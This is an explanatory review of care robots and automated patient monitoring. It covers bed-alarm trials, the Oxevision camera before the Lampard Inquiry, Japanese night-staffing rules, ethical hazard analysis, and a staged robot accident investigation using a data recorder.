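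Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, describe the robot as a fourth member of a group that already has conflicts among the older person, the family and the professionals. Whoever controls the robot's settings can change the duties of the people in the group. If Louis turns the alerts off, his family can't fairly be blamed for failing to come, but if they turn the alerts on, they take on the job of answering them, possibly at night. The 2014 chapter suggests that paid carers might have priority over relatives in controlling the robot, since relatives may have money at stake, but it adds that paid carers also have divided loyalties because they look after several people.

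These findings came from a project with other aims. They show which arguments people make, but Jenkins and Draper deliberately gave no counts, so we can't tell how many people would insist on the alerts if Louis were their own father.

### Measuring and judging

Across the four studies, people were most willing to let a robot measure a patient's condition and report the result. They preferred that a person still decide what a reading means and what to do about it, partly for safety, since a person may notice something the robot misses, and partly because they valued spending time with patients.

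The division of responsibility is less clear when a robot sends alerts. Caregivers who ask for a message if a resident is unwell are also leaving the robot to determine what counts as unwell. A robot that only displayed a pulse of 110 would leave that judgement to the nurse, but one that alerts her only above 120 treats 110 as not urgent, and she never sees it. Staff who say they want to keep clinical judgement may therefore give up some of it by accepting the factory alert settings.

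The groups also care about different parts of the job. Paid staff mostly want to avoid missing anything and to be able to intervene. An alert can relieve relatives' worry but also give them a new duty. Older people often accept monitoring by professionals but want some control over what gets reported and to whom. Without that control, residents of a care home might stop telling the robot things, even if it does everything the nurses want.

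### The work of keeping Temi running

Only one of these studies followed a robot in daily use. Ramirez-Nethersole (2026) spent about two days a week in a nursing home near Barcelona that was trying out Temi, a wheeled robot with a touchscreen. Her account, *Placing a Robot*, covers the first seven weeks, from mid-April to early June 2023. Thirty women from the more independent sections of the home took part. The project team had programmed Temi to announce meals, give the news and weather, join in the weekly music session and hold conversations.

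Two engineers spent most of an afternoon mapping the dining room. Afterwards the tables and chairs had to stay in place, because even small changes could stop the robot finding its way. The engineers came back only twice, so a caregiver did most of the upkeep. She typed in lines for the robot to speak, fixed its frequent faults, encouraged residents to talk to it and rephrased their questions so that it could answer. When she and her colleagues were busy with residents, the robot did nothing for long periods. The home had also assigned a nurse to monitor how it was working, so two members of staff were watching the robot, with no extra supervision for the residents.

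One morning a caregiver turned on the robot Temi and left the room to see how it would work without her. A few minutes later a colleague called her on the walkie-talkie and asked her to switch it off "because it had gone mad". It had started following someone around and did not respond to commands. No harm was done because another member of staff happened to be there, though nobody had planned it.

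Temi also interfered with care that had worked well before. The woman who led the music session used to hold residents' hands, but with Temi there she had to stand beside it and operate it, so the home stopped using Temi in the session. When residents tried to chat with Temi, it sometimes treated their remarks as requests for medical or emergency help. If a robot were responsible for raising alarms, the same mistake would send staff rushing to someone who wanted a conversation. By the end, Temi spent most of its time switched off at the back of the room.

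*Towards a sociology of healthcare robots* (Robins, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a review of assistive robots in care settings, uses the term "mutual labour". In Barcelona, the labour was rather one-sided. The robot there, Temi, did somewhat better with video calls to families, which were new and did not disrupt staff's existing work. These findings cover only one robot in one home, during the first seven weeks of a year-long project. Other monitoring devices may not need as much upkeep as Temi. A wall-mounted fall sensor, for example, would need no map of the furniture and nobody to write its dialogue.

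### Saying and doing

The Singapore nurses had barely used a robot, and the American, Mexican and Chilean participants judged theirs from a video. Both groups could report accurately what they value, but they were much less able to predict how they would behave after a hundred nights with a robot that had not yet made a mistake.

A nurse who says that she will always check the robot probably means it. She pictures one check, with the risk to the patient fresh in her mind, but on a ward she would have to check hundreds of times between other jobs and would usually find nothing wrong. Like the students who checked circuit boards after a robot, she could work hard and still miss its errors. Her promise is good evidence that she accepts accountability for the patient, but it is a poor guide to what she will notice.

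People can also expect too little of a robot. A nurse who expects it to be extra work may find after a month that it saves her an hour a shift. The Barcelona staff, by contrast, hoped for a machine that would work independently but ended up leaving it switched off, which interviews in advance could not have revealed.

The interview studies also include few patients or residents. Ramirez-Nethersole expected residents to talk readily about Temi, but most declined, saying that robots had nothing to do with them or fearing they would say something ignorant. Only two gave formal interviews, on condition that she did not record them and let them remove anything from her notes. The Singapore study included no patients, and the nursing-home study had only five residents. The wishes of the people a robot would watch are therefore the least well known, particularly those of people with dementia.

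### The case for keeping the whole job human

Some critics think that a robot should have no responsibility for patients at all. They could still accept a hospital using a robot to measure a pulse, much as it uses a thermometer, as long as it requires staff to carry out every check they did before and never to assume a patient is being watched because a robot is in the room.

One reason is that watching a patient is hard to separate from the rest of care. A nurse who comes to take blood pressure may also see that the patient hasn't touched her breakfast or is holding her side. If a robot takes over the blood-pressure round, the hospital gets the same readings but loses the other observations, and its records will not show the loss. An essay published by IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, explains a philosopher's criteria for good care. According to one of them, an organisation that splits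 a care task into too many stages and shares them among too many people makes the rest of good care impossible.

Human supervision may not solve the problem. Suppose a nurse needs two minutes to check each of 20 patients, or 40 minutes in all, and a robot takes over the round. If she repeats every reading, the robot saves her no time. If she repeats two of the 20, she saves 36 minutes but has only a one-in-ten chance of catching any particular wrong reading. Taking fewer readings also means she knows less about the patients and gets less practice, so she may be slower to recognise trouble when the robot breaks down.

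The arrangement is also unfair to her, because the hospital or the patient's family will probably hold her accountable for an emergency she had no way of knowing about.

Defenders of robots usually answer that there are too few carers. But *A critique of robotics in health care* (Lipp et al., 2022) argues that European innovation policy, helped by attractive themes such as independent living, made the connection between an ageing population and care robots, and that this connection wasn't inevitable. A critic can add that governments and employers choose how many carers to pay for. If a robot makes a badly staffed ward look adequately watched, they have less reason to hire more carers.

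This is a strong argument against replacing a nurse who is present, but a much weaker one where there is no carer. Brenda Marquis looked for home carers and could not find enough of them. Louis lay on the floor while his family did not know he had fallen. For someone in his position, the alternative to a robot that misses one fall in five may be that nobody learns of any fall until the next visit. A better care budget could change that, but perhaps not for years, and he may fall before then.

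A family also can't easily use a monitoring robot without giving it some responsibility. If Louis's daughter-in-law goes to work because she expects the robot to alert her when he falls, she is relying on it to do that job, even if she doesn't call this responsibility. She would do better to say so openly, find out how often the robot misses a fall, and decide who will come if she can't.

The critic can still fairly reply that a robot brought in for hours when nobody is there may lead people to visit less at other times. Jenkins and Draper list fewer visits among the benefits of monitoring, because carers no longer have to call round just to check that all is well. This does help a tired family. But a daughter-in-law who calls round to see whether Louis has fallen might also notice that he is feverish or has stopped eating, and a fall alert would detect neither. A care home can promise to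 keep its night rounds, and staffing rules may hold it to that promise, but nothing similar stops Louis's visits from gradually becoming less frequent.

The case for giving a robot responsibility is therefore strongest for the hours when nobody was watching the patient before. Where a person already keeps watch, anyone who wants to withdraw that person should first have to show what the robot would miss. The nurses in Singapore hoped the robot would give them more time, but they were right to want to keep checking, and they would need time set aside to do it.

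## Automated patient monitoring already in use

Few robots have monitored patients long enough to provide useful evidence, but simpler devices have done parts of the job for years. Hospitals put alarms under patients who might fall, mental health wards in England have cameras in bedrooms, and Japan lets care homes employ fewer people at night if they install sensors. Unlike assistive robots, these devices stay in one place and don't prompt patients or talk with them.

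Like a monitoring robot, automated monitors already in use sense something, interpret it and alert a person, who has to act. Evidence from their use can therefore help to show whether staff answer alerts, whether they keep checking in person, and whether patients come to less harm. It can't show how a robot's face, voice or good manners would change any of this. It also reveals little about a home like the Marquises', which has no nurse on site. Institutions, rather than individual carers, largely decided how much of the watching to give to the device.

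### Alarms on hospital beds

A bed-exit alarm is usually a pressure pad on a bed or chair. When the patient's weight comes off the pad, the alarm sounds or pages a nurse. It can't hold the patient up, so preventing a fall mostly depends on somebody arriving in time.

A trial published in 2012 tested these alarms over 18 months in an American city hospital, covering 27,672 patients. The investigators matched 16 nursing units in pairs and assigned them at random. Staff on eight units received education, training and technical help to encourage them to use the alarms. The other eight units also had alarms, but nobody promoted their use.

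Units in the campaign used alarms on 64 of every 1,000 patient-days, compared with fewer than two on the other units, but the trial found no significant effect on falls. The ratio comparing the change in falls on the two sets of units was 1.09 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.53), where 1 would mean no difference. The trial also found no difference in the number of patients who fell, in injuries from falls, or in how many patients staff physically restrained.

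This is weaker evidence against the alarm itself than it may seem, because even after the campaign, staff used alarms on only about 6 per cent of patient-days. If the patients with alarms would otherwise have had a quarter of a unit's falls, and the alarms prevented one in five of those, the unit's total would drop by 5 per cent, which this trial would probably have missed. The trial shows that urging nurses to use more alarms did not make wards noticeably safer, but the alarms may still have prevented some falls.

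Ronald Shorr, one of the investigators, suspected alarm fatigue. In Fierce Healthcare's *Preventing patient falls more valuable than bed alarms*, he compares bed alarms to car alarms, which people hear so often that they stop reacting. If he is right, nurses had become less willing to comply with alerts. But a nurse who runs to every alarm can also arrive too late, and the fall figures alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

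Other trials have not shown that alarms reduce falls either. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty*, the plan for a later Australian trial, cites a 2018 Cochrane review that pooled two studies and estimated the relative risk of falling with an alarm at 0.93. The confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 2.24, so alarms might have cut the risk by more than half or more than doubled it. In a newer trial of wireless motion sensors, somewhat more patients fell while the sensors were in use, though chance could explain the increase. For nursing homes, *Alarming and/or Alerting Device Effectiveness in Reducing Falls in Long-Term Care* found that the literature's most frequently mentioned barrier was that alarms did not work on their own, followed by alarm fatigue among carers. A count of themes can't measure an effect, but this one is consistent with the hospital results.

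### Taking the alarms away

*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of reducing or removing alarms in 18 Melbourne hospital wards that already used them. All the wards began with their usual practice. Pairs of wards then switched, in random order, either to using alarms for fewer than 3 per cent of patients or to using none. The trial lasted ten months and covered 157,037 bed-days.

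Before the trial started, managers and clinicians voted on how many falls the alarms would have to prevent to justify their cost, the staff time and the disturbance to patients. They settled on two per 1,000 bed-days. A full 30-bed ward has 900 bed-days in a 30-day month and, at the rates in this trial, about nine falls. They were therefore willing to accept nearly two more falls a month on such a ward without the alarms.

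| Alarm use | Average falls per 1,000 bed-days | Estimated change from usual use (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 9.94 | – |
| Reduced | 11.15 | +0.22 (−1.89 to +2.34) |
| None | 10.31 | +0.90 (−2.41 to +4.21) |

The estimates in the last column allow for differences between wards and months, so they don't match the simple averages. For reduced use, the one-sided limit that Pu and colleagues had chosen as their test was just under two extra falls, and they concluded that using fewer alarms was no worse by the committee's standard. For no alarms, the limit was 3.68, so it remains unclear whether using none is worse by that standard. A hospital that would accept only one extra fall per 1,000 bed-days couldn't draw that conclusion for either approach.

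Staff also found it hard to give up the alarms. They could still use one if they judged that a patient's safety required it, and wards that were supposed to have no alarms in use had none in only 29 of 45 monthly counts. The trial therefore compared more alarm use with less, and seldom compared alarm use with none.

Nurses may have resumed some of the monitoring themselves. On wards that reduced alarm use, the share of patients placed where staff could see them from outside the room rose by about 8 percentage points. But on wards that tried to do without alarms, the share of patients with a call bell within reach fell by about 6 percentage points. The weekly audits did not count how often nurses checked on patients, so the trial can't show whether an alarm leads to fewer checks.

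Patients slept with fewer interruptions from alarms on the wards that eliminated them, although they did not rate their sleep better overall.

In an earlier observational study that Pu and colleagues cite, 52 per cent of alarm activations were false, and when no nurse was already in the room, one took 65 seconds on average to respond. These findings may help explain why alarms do so little. An unsteady person can stand up and fall in much less than 65 seconds. A better sensor would not get a nurse there sooner unless it could detect earlier that the patient was about to get up.

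Hospitals buy bed alarms, and nurses usually decide which patients need them. Nurses seem fairly selective, since most patients never get one. An alarm can detect a patient getting up long before anyone can help, and a robot that only passed on the same alert would have the same problem.

### A camera in the bedroom

Oxevision monitors patients through an infrared camera near the bedroom ceiling. It is made by the British company Oxehealth, which now trades as LIO. According to the BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units*, half of the public trusts that run England's mental health wards have used it.

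Staff check a patient's pulse and breathing by opening a clear video from the room's camera for 15 seconds. When the system raises an alert, they see 15 seconds of blurred video instead, as Oxford Health's *Oxevision camera-sensors and the care in your room* explains to patients. RDaSH's *Vision based patient monitoring system (VBPMS) policy*, written for staff at a trust in northern England, adds that they can review the last 24 hours of pulse and breathing rates, receive alerts to "high-risk activity" and read reports on how active a patient has been.

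Staff on these wards have to look in on patients at set intervals, and at night, opening the door or shining a torch can wake them. With the camera, a nurse can check a patient's pulse and breathing on a screen without disturbing him. But she then misses whatever else she would have noticed at the bedside, as she does when a robot takes over the blood-pressure round.

CQC's *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services*, a guide for the inspectors of England's care regulator, describes the use of such systems as widespread since at least 2018. NHS England, which oversees the health service, did not publish its *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* until February 2025. The principles require providers to define what they will use a technology for when they buy it. *Do remote monitoring systems compromise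 patients' rights?* says the eight principles should help clinicians decide whether a technology is the most appropriate and least restrictive way to care for a patient. NSUN, a campaign network, called the principles "vague and disappointing" because they leave it to each trust to make sure that its use of the technology is legal and ethical. CQC's *Vision based monitoring systems* advises providers not to use the cameras for surveillance.

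Defining the camera's purpose at the start should help clarify who is responsible for watching the patient. If a trust buys the camera only to take pulses, nurses have no reason to assume that it will also detect a patient harming himself. If the trust buys it for both, somebody has to explain what it can miss.

At a hearing of the Lampard Inquiry (2026), Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, two statisticians from the University of Oxford, testified that automated pulse readings can match those taken on a ward, but only under specific conditions. The patient has to keep still, and tattoos can interfere. The tests covered only a certain range of skin tones. Studies in mental health settings did not report patients' skin colour, so Christodoulou could not tell whether those studies had included a suitable range of people.

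### A safety net between checks

The Lampard Inquiry is investigating the deaths of about 2,000 people under mental health services in Essex between 2000 and 2023. It has taken evidence about Oxevision but has not yet made findings on it. The inquiry's recommendations should come in 2027, according to Pharmacy Business.

The Essex trust has conceded part of the campaigners' case. According to NSUN's account of the hearing on 14 October 2025, the trust accepted that staff could rely on the system too much and that little besides its new internal policies prevented them from misusing the live video. Pharmacy Business reports that the trust apologised to bereaved families and told the Inquiry that it had improved training and now actively sought patients' consent. The manufacturer replied that the system had played a critical role in preventing harm, according to a BBC report reproduced by Patient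 Safety Learning.

An admission that over-reliance could happen doesn't establish how often it did, or whether it caused a particular patient's death. The more detailed evidence about how trusts divided the work of watching patients comes from the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026), which covers four trusts in England outside Essex. None of them intended the camera to replace a nurse's checks.

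North East London NHS Foundation Trust called Oxevision, a camera-based system, a "safety net" between the observations that staff had to make. If a nurse looks in every hour, nobody may be watching in between, and an alert then could save a life. But this works only if knowing about the camera doesn't make the nurse's own checks shorter or less attentive. The robot's inspection may have had that effect on the students checking circuit boards in Berlin.

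East London NHS Foundation Trust uses Oxevision only in seclusion rooms, where staff isolate patients who may be a danger to others. Its director of nursing, Evah Marufu, listed an extra safety net among the benefits and an "ongoing need to guard against substitution for in-person observation" among the risks. She did not report how often staff had relied on the system instead of observing patients in person.

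The trusts have reached different decisions about the same product:

- North East London's safety assessment in 2021 considered the chance that staff would fail to act when a patient was at risk, and rated it acceptable. The trust later put the system in bedrooms on many wards. In July 2025 an internal review recommended removing it from all bedrooms, citing significant safety concerns, doubts about consent, harm to personal care and too little evidence that it worked. The trust has kept it in seclusion rooms and in rooms for people whom the police have detained under mental health law.
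- Oxford Health has gone the other way and was due to have Oxevision in 25 of its 26 mental health wards by June 2026. Staff and patients gave generally positive feedback, but the loss of some of the trust's computer systems limited what it could report about outcomes.
- South London and Maudsley used the system in two units and identified no problems. It stopped because one patient's placement ended and a seclusion room moved.

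North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare Trust's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient care* (2025) describes a pilot on two wards. After six months, staff were positive about physical health monitoring, patients' sleep and the use of fewer restrictions. Staff can judge whether a camera saves them from waking a patient but, like the Berlin students, they may not know whether they have begun to miss things.

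### Did patients come to less harm?

Donnelly and Christodoulou reviewed 45 papers on Oxevision for the Lampard Inquiry. One study, by Ndebele and colleagues in 2024, reported 44 per cent less self-harm in bedrooms on wards with the system, relative to comparison wards, a statistically significant result. But self-harm on the Oxevision wards themselves fell by only 22 per cent, which could be due to chance.

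Both figures come from the same data. If each group of wards started with 100 incidents, a 22 per cent reduction leaves 78 on the Oxevision wards. For 78 to be 44 per cent below the comparison figure, incidents on the comparison wards must have risen to about 139. Much of the apparent benefit therefore comes from an unexplained increase on wards without cameras.

The larger figure could still be right. If something was making self-harm more common across the hospital, the cameras may have protected patients from it, and a before-and-after comparison would not show this. Donnelly said she would be much more impressed if many comparison wards had shown the same rise. With only a few wards, one or two new patients could account for it. The researchers also did not assign the cameras at random, so the wards may have differed from the start.

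A study of two dementia wards found fewer falls at night and fewer trips to the emergency department after cameras were installed, but it had no comparison wards. In 2026 Kekic and colleagues combined incident reports from six trusts and found what they called a "promising association" with fewer safety incidents. A journal had retracted an earlier version because some of the authors worked for Oxehealth and had disclosed this elsewhere in the paper but not in the section on conflicts of interest. Kekic disagreed with the retraction on behalf of all the authors.

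Griffiths and colleagues reviewed 32 studies and found too little evidence that surveillance technology on mental health wards achieved its aims. A review that the regulator, CQC, commissioned for its *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025) also found the evidence limited. Donnelly and Christodoulou themselves concluded that there was "low to moderate support" for the idea that such systems improve some safety outcomes.

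Fiona Scolding, the manufacturer's barrister, argued that clinicians often rely on observational studies, that randomised trials are difficult and sometimes unethical in mental health care, and that companies commonly pay for research on their own products. Donnelly accepted much of this, but said that such research often has safeguards, such as an independent board to monitor the data. Christodoulou thought randomised trials were possible if researchers designed them carefully. The Melbourne trial shows that hospitals can randomise whole wards, although it excluded mental health wards, where consent and privacy are harder to handle.

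### Savings from fewer hours of watching

The clearest sign of a conflict over the camera's purpose is in the economic studies. Some patients need continuous one-to-one observation by staff, which is expensive. Economists at the York Health Economics Consortium, with funding from Oxehealth, modelled how costs would change if wards with Oxevision needed fewer hours of it.

The model assumed a 20 per cent reduction for acute adult wards. The confidence interval ran from a 36 per cent reduction to a 13 per cent increase, and the system no longer saved money without the assumed reduction. For psychiatric intensive care units, it assumed a 7 per cent reduction, but the data were also compatible with a 41 per cent increase. The estimated savings for an average ward were £72,000 a year, which fell to £1,140 when the reduction in one-to-one observation was left out.

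Yet the Lampard Inquiry has repeatedly heard that Oxevision should not replace one-to-one observation. A trust that follows this advice strictly can expect little of the £72,000. The two positions are compatible if the camera prevents crises, so that fewer patients need one-to-one observation. But clinicians might also end one-to-one observation sooner because they know the camera will be on afterwards. In that case, they have handed some of the watching to the camera, even if the procedure doesn't describe it that way.

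Nobody has firmly established that hours of human observation fell. The study of dementia wards reported a 71 per cent reduction, but the researchers did not analyse the figure further because the hospital had changed its policy during the same period. Hours of one-to-one observation also measure only part of how staff watch patients. If a nurse made every routine round on time but spent ten seconds at each door instead of thirty, these figures would not change.

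Fewer hours may not be bad for the patient, either. Donnelly pointed out that the patient might sleep through the night, but might also go longer without seeing anyone and feel that nobody was looking after him. Both outcomes look the same in a cost model that counts every hour saved as a benefit.

### Fewer staff at night in Japan

English trusts say that the camera does not replace anyone's checks. In Japan, the government has specified how much staff time monitoring devices can replace. Care homes there receive a bonus if their night staffing exceeds the legal minimum, normally by at least one person. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, in *介護ロボットの活用の促進* ("Promoting the use of care robots"), lowered this threshold to 0.9 of a person for homes with devices that detect residents' movements. The title mentions robots because the ministry usually groups such sensors with care robots.

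The ministry relaxed the rule in 2021 by reducing the share of residents who had to have a device and adding a much larger staffing concession for homes that monitored everyone (Osaka City, 2021).

| Rule | Residents with a device | Extra night staff needed for the bonus | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 1 | – |
| With devices, before 2021 | At least 15% | 0.9 | A committee on using the devices safely and effectively |
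| With devices, from 2021 | At least 10% | 0.9 | The change Osaka City lists is the lower share |
| New tier, from 2021 | 100% | 0.6 | Intercoms or similar equipment, safety arrangements, steps to reduce staff workload |

A fraction of a person can be pictured as part of a shift. Suppose a home is legally required to have at least two people on its ten-hour night shift. To earn the standard bonus, it needs a third person for all ten hours. If every resident had a monitoring device, the third person could go home after six. For the other four hours, two people would answer every alert. If both were helping a resident to the toilet, the next alert would have to wait, even though they could use the intercom to tell each other where they were.

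The new tier requires ten times as many devices for only four times the staffing reduction. In a home with 100 residents, ten devices are enough to reduce the extra staffing by 0.1 of a person, and a hundred devices reduce it by 0.4.

These figures cover staff above the legal minimum, whom a home can do without if it gives up the bonus. In 2021, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare also relaxed the minimum itself for night staff in conventional nursing homes that used monitoring devices. A 2024 notice extended this to geriatric health facilities, which provide care and rehabilitation, and to some other services. Relaxing the minimum matters more, because no other rule then requires a home to keep the worker it has taken off the night shift.

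The 2024 revision added some supervision. According to Takatsuki City's guide for care providers, many kinds of care service have three years to set up a required committee on residents' safety, the quality of care and staff workload. Homes can also receive a new monthly bonus of 10 units, the measure in which Japan sets care fees, if they use at least one monitoring device or similar technology, keep improving how they work and submit data on the results. The bonus rises to 100 units if the data confirm an improvement and the homes use several kinds of technology and divide tasks suitably among staff, for example by employing care assistants.

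Here the government lets devices do part of the watching and allows homes that use them to have fewer staff available for in-person checks. Each home's managers choose whether to do this, while night-shift workers have less say. A worker who distrusts the sensors can go back to frequent rounds, but she has fewer colleagues to help her. The rules don't set the number of rounds, so they don't show whether in-person checks have decreased.

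They also can't show whether residents were as safe. Osaka City's summary says the ministry took trial results into account in 2021, but gives no figures for falls, response times or workload. A good trial would measure all three and include nights when a device failed or several residents needed help at once. Cutting routine rounds could make ordinary nights easier for staff but still leave them short-handed on such nights. The data that homes now submit for the bonus could help settle this if they cover accidents and missed alerts as well as hours saved.

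## Tracing responsibility before and after an accident

A care home that relies on sensors at night may go years without a serious failure. When one happens, relatives will want to know who should have been watching the resident, and the manager, the night staff and the manufacturer may each name someone else. Asking each person what they expect the device to do could reveal some of these disagreements before an accident.

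### What users expect of Ari

Safety engineers use a method called HAZOP (short for "hazard and operability") for questions like this. A team applies a list of guide words to each function of a system, asking, for example, what would happen if it came too late. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to the ethical hazards of assistive robots. Its guide words are MORE, LESS, EARLY, LATE, OPPOSITE, IN ADDITION and NEVER. Each is used to compare what the robot does with what its user expects, so the method is well suited to finding over-trust.

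They tried it on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, in the same Robot House where people had solved Sudoku puzzles. Five people took part, all of whom helped write the paper. They gave Ari three functions: reminding its user to take medicine, offering a video call when she seemed lonely, and suggesting exercises when she had not moved for a while. Time was short, and the published results cover only the video calls, the exercise suggestions and Ari's physical design. The results list 21 hazards, but several recur under different headings, so there are about a dozen distinct ones.

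One hazard is that the user believes the robot, Ari, is monitoring her when it is not. The group thought this could happen if Ari had more autonomy than she realised and learned when she preferred not to be watched. Ari might then stop monitoring her in line with her wishes, while she or her family still took the absence of an alert to mean that she was safe.

The exercise coaching creates another hazard. A user who gets regular advice on stretching may start to trust Ari on wider medical matters. She might then ask it about chest pain, or take its silence about the pain as a good sign. The group also imagined Ari wrongly classifying her as lonely and causing her to doubt her own feelings. Many viewers of the medicine video were similarly quick to blame the user's memory.

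The trial shows that five researchers could use the method to think of hazards. Most believed they would have missed some of these without it, but no comparison group looked for hazards in Ari by other means. No nurse, carer or older person took part, although one aim of the method is to include people whom technical discussions usually leave out. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that using themselves as participants may have biased the results, and propose a larger study with a more varied group.

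Their tables list no hazards under NEVER, which is probably the most useful guide word for monitoring. In an invented example, a robot watches for falls in the flat of a woman who lives alone and sends alerts to her daughter. Applying NEVER to that function might produce the following table.

| What the robot never does | What people expect | Who could prevent the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a fall in the bathroom, where it has no camera | The daughter thinks it covers the whole flat | The installer, by showing both women which rooms it covers |
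| Sends an alert while the internet is down | Both women think silence means that all is well | The manufacturer, by adding a second connection and a regular message that the robot is working |
| Calls anyone else if the daughter does not answer | The daughter thinks the warden gets a call too | The family and the warden, by agreeing who is second in line |

Nobody would discover any of these gaps on an ordinary day. The gap in the third row involves no fault, because the robot calls the only number it has.

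### A British standard for ethical hazards

Menon and colleagues matched their hazards where they could to those in the 2023 edition of BS 8611, the British standard on the ethical design and use of robots. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, describe the first edition, published in 2016. It defines an ethical hazard as "a potential source of ethical harm", and ethical harm as anything likely to damage psychological, societal or environmental well-being. The risk depends on how often people meet the hazard and how severe it is. This edition lists 20 hazards and risks, with advice on reducing each and checking that the remedy works. It is guidance for designers and not a code of practice.

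The standard lists both loss of trust and deception, so it covers trust that is too low as well as trust that rests on a false belief. A user who wrongly thinks Ari is watching her counts as deceived even if no one lied to her.

Winfield and Winkle demonstrate an assessment on RoboTed, an imaginary robot teddy bear. One of its functions lets parents watch and listen to their child from elsewhere. They rate the risk that parents will come to depend on this as high, and recommend removing the function. They concede that there are no agreed measures of over-trust, so the rating is their own judgement and another team could rate the same risk as medium.

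Their remedy is easier to accept for a toy than for a care robot, because a child whose teddy bear cannot supervise her should still have a parent nearby. If a designer removed fall detection because relatives might rely on it too much, someone who lives alone could have no one to notice a fall. The designer would instead have to make relying on it safer, for example with the regular message in the table above.

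### Rose on the kitchen floor

Winfield and Winkle call this kind of assessment the opposite face of accident investigation. In the same year, *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) worked through an imaginary accident to show how an investigation might go. Rose, an elderly woman, lives in a retirement complex flat with movement sensors and an assistance robot. The robot fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and should raise the alarm if she falls. Her neighbour Barbara finds her on the floor. The robot is moving around the flat with no apparent purpose and has not called anyone.

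The investigators interview Rose, Barbara, the paramedics, the manager of the complex and Michelle, the cleaner, who was the last person to see Rose before the fall. They also get a report from Rose's doctor. Rose remembers climbing on a chair to reach a high cupboard and slipping, but nothing after that. She had not put on her fall bracelet that day, and the paramedics' account suggests she was too weak to make herself heard more than two metres away. Barbara was so shocked that she doesn't recall seeing the robot. Michelle describes her weekly routine, which includes wiping the robot all over with disinfectant, as the complex requires.

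The investigators then read the robot's data recorder. It shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the devices in the flat, including around the time of the fall. Data from its camera and navigation sensors look wrong. The recorder has no record of a fall, but the robot had asked aloud for help with its connection several times. Rose was the person most likely to hear this, and she probably did not understand the problem.

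To sort causes from mere circumstances, the investigators use a method called why-because analysis. They list the events, including things that should have happened and didn't, and ask of each possible cause whether the outcome would have been the same without it. They conclude that there were two accidents. The robot played no part in the first, Rose's fall. The second was the failure to raise the alarm, and there all four of the ways in which the robot might have learned of her fall had failed:

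- Rose could have called out, but the robot was too far away, probably because it did not know where she was without the hub.
- The robot's own sensors could have detected the fall, but the disinfectant had almost certainly damaged them.
- The sensors in the flat could have detected it, but their data reached the robot only through the hub.
- The bracelet could have signalled it, but Rose had forgotten to put it on, and it also worked through the hub.

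According to the analysis, Rose was not responsible for the hours she spent on the floor, because her bracelet could not have alerted anyone while the hub was disconnected. A relative who heard only that she wasn't wearing it might well blame her for those hours. She did contribute to the fall itself by climbing on the chair.

The same test can be too lenient when several things fail together. Working sensors would not have helped Rose either, since the robot still could not have sent an alarm. But wiping sensors with disinfectant is risky, because on another day the connection might have worked and the damaged sensors alone could have left her without help.

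Most of the failures come from decisions that people made long before Rose fell. The complex told Michelle to disinfect the robot, apparently without asking how this would affect it. The designers made the bracelet, the flat's sensors and the robot's alarm all depend on one hub, and had the robot report a network fault to an elderly resident who could not fix it. Winfield and colleagues recommend a backup connection through the mobile phone network and a fault message that goes to a maintenance engineer. They also recommend better microphones, a hub that can make emergency calls directly, and a robot that reminds Rose about her bracelet.

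The last recommendation is to advise the cleaner, Michelle, not to use disinfectant on the robot. She was following instructions, though, so the manager would have to change them and find another way to control infection.

The imaginary investigators never ask how much people depended on the robot. Perhaps Rose became careless about her bracelet once she had a robot that was supposed to notice falls, or the staff stopped checking on her. The answers might not change the technical repairs, but they would affect how the complex should introduce the repaired robot to its next resident.

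### What a recorder can and cannot show

Winfield and colleagues argue that robots should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. For the humanoid robot Pepper, they would expect it to record joint movements, everything the robot said or displayed, its battery level, internet connection, position and software decisions, and samples of what its cameras and microphones picked up. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) proposes an open standard for such recorders. The first draft, described in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022), specifies only the data and their format.

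Human witnesses can miss what a robot says or does. In *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021), 22 people played Rose's neighbour in online interviews. Illustrations showed them Rose on the floor, and her robot told them that it could not connect to the internet while they decided what to do. Minutes later, the interviewer asked what they had seen. Several did not mention that the robot had spoken or moved closer, even when the interviewer asked about it directly.

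Some participants may not have been concentrating, since they were looking at drawings on a video call from home or work, and 16 of the 22 were 35 or younger. A real neighbour would be more frightened, which could make her memory better or worse. Either way, a recorder's log would contain the robot's words, which are the best clue to why no alarm went out.

A recorder keeps only recent data and overwrites the rest, and the one in Rose's robot held 24 hours. If disinfectant ruined the sensors over several months, the log would show bad readings but not when they began, and the investigators would still need Michelle to tell them about the cleaning. No log could show what Rose believed the robot would do for her. Over-trust is partly a belief, so investigators have to ask people about it, and by then the accident may have changed their answers.

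Some robots may soon offer an explanation as well as a log. In a 2024 conference paper, Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues discuss robots that can give detailed accounts of their own behaviour and of what the people around them did. A fluent account could mislead an investigator who relied on it alone. Software that misread the scene when Rose fell may also misdescribe it afterwards, so investigators would need to compare its account with the log.

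### Staging the accident

The accident in the 2020 paper was fiction, and its creators wrote both the evidence and the solution. They later staged it with a real robot and investigators who did not know the solution. In a pilot in April 2022, five colleagues from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory played the resident, neighbour, paramedic, cleaner and manager. All five were men, so the character Rose became Ross. Two researchers from Oxford inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and studied the log of a Pepper robot. Winfield reports that the investigators correctly worked out the robot's role and recommended changes in how people operated it. He withheld the details so that the team could reuse the scenario.

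The full event followed in July, with one expert in accident investigation and one in robot safety. They also reached the right answer, according to RoboTIPS, the research project that organised the events. RoboTIPS promised a full report, but its list of *publications and useful links* does not include one. The two successes are encouraging, but no other investigators tried the same case without the log, so it is unclear how much the recorder helped.

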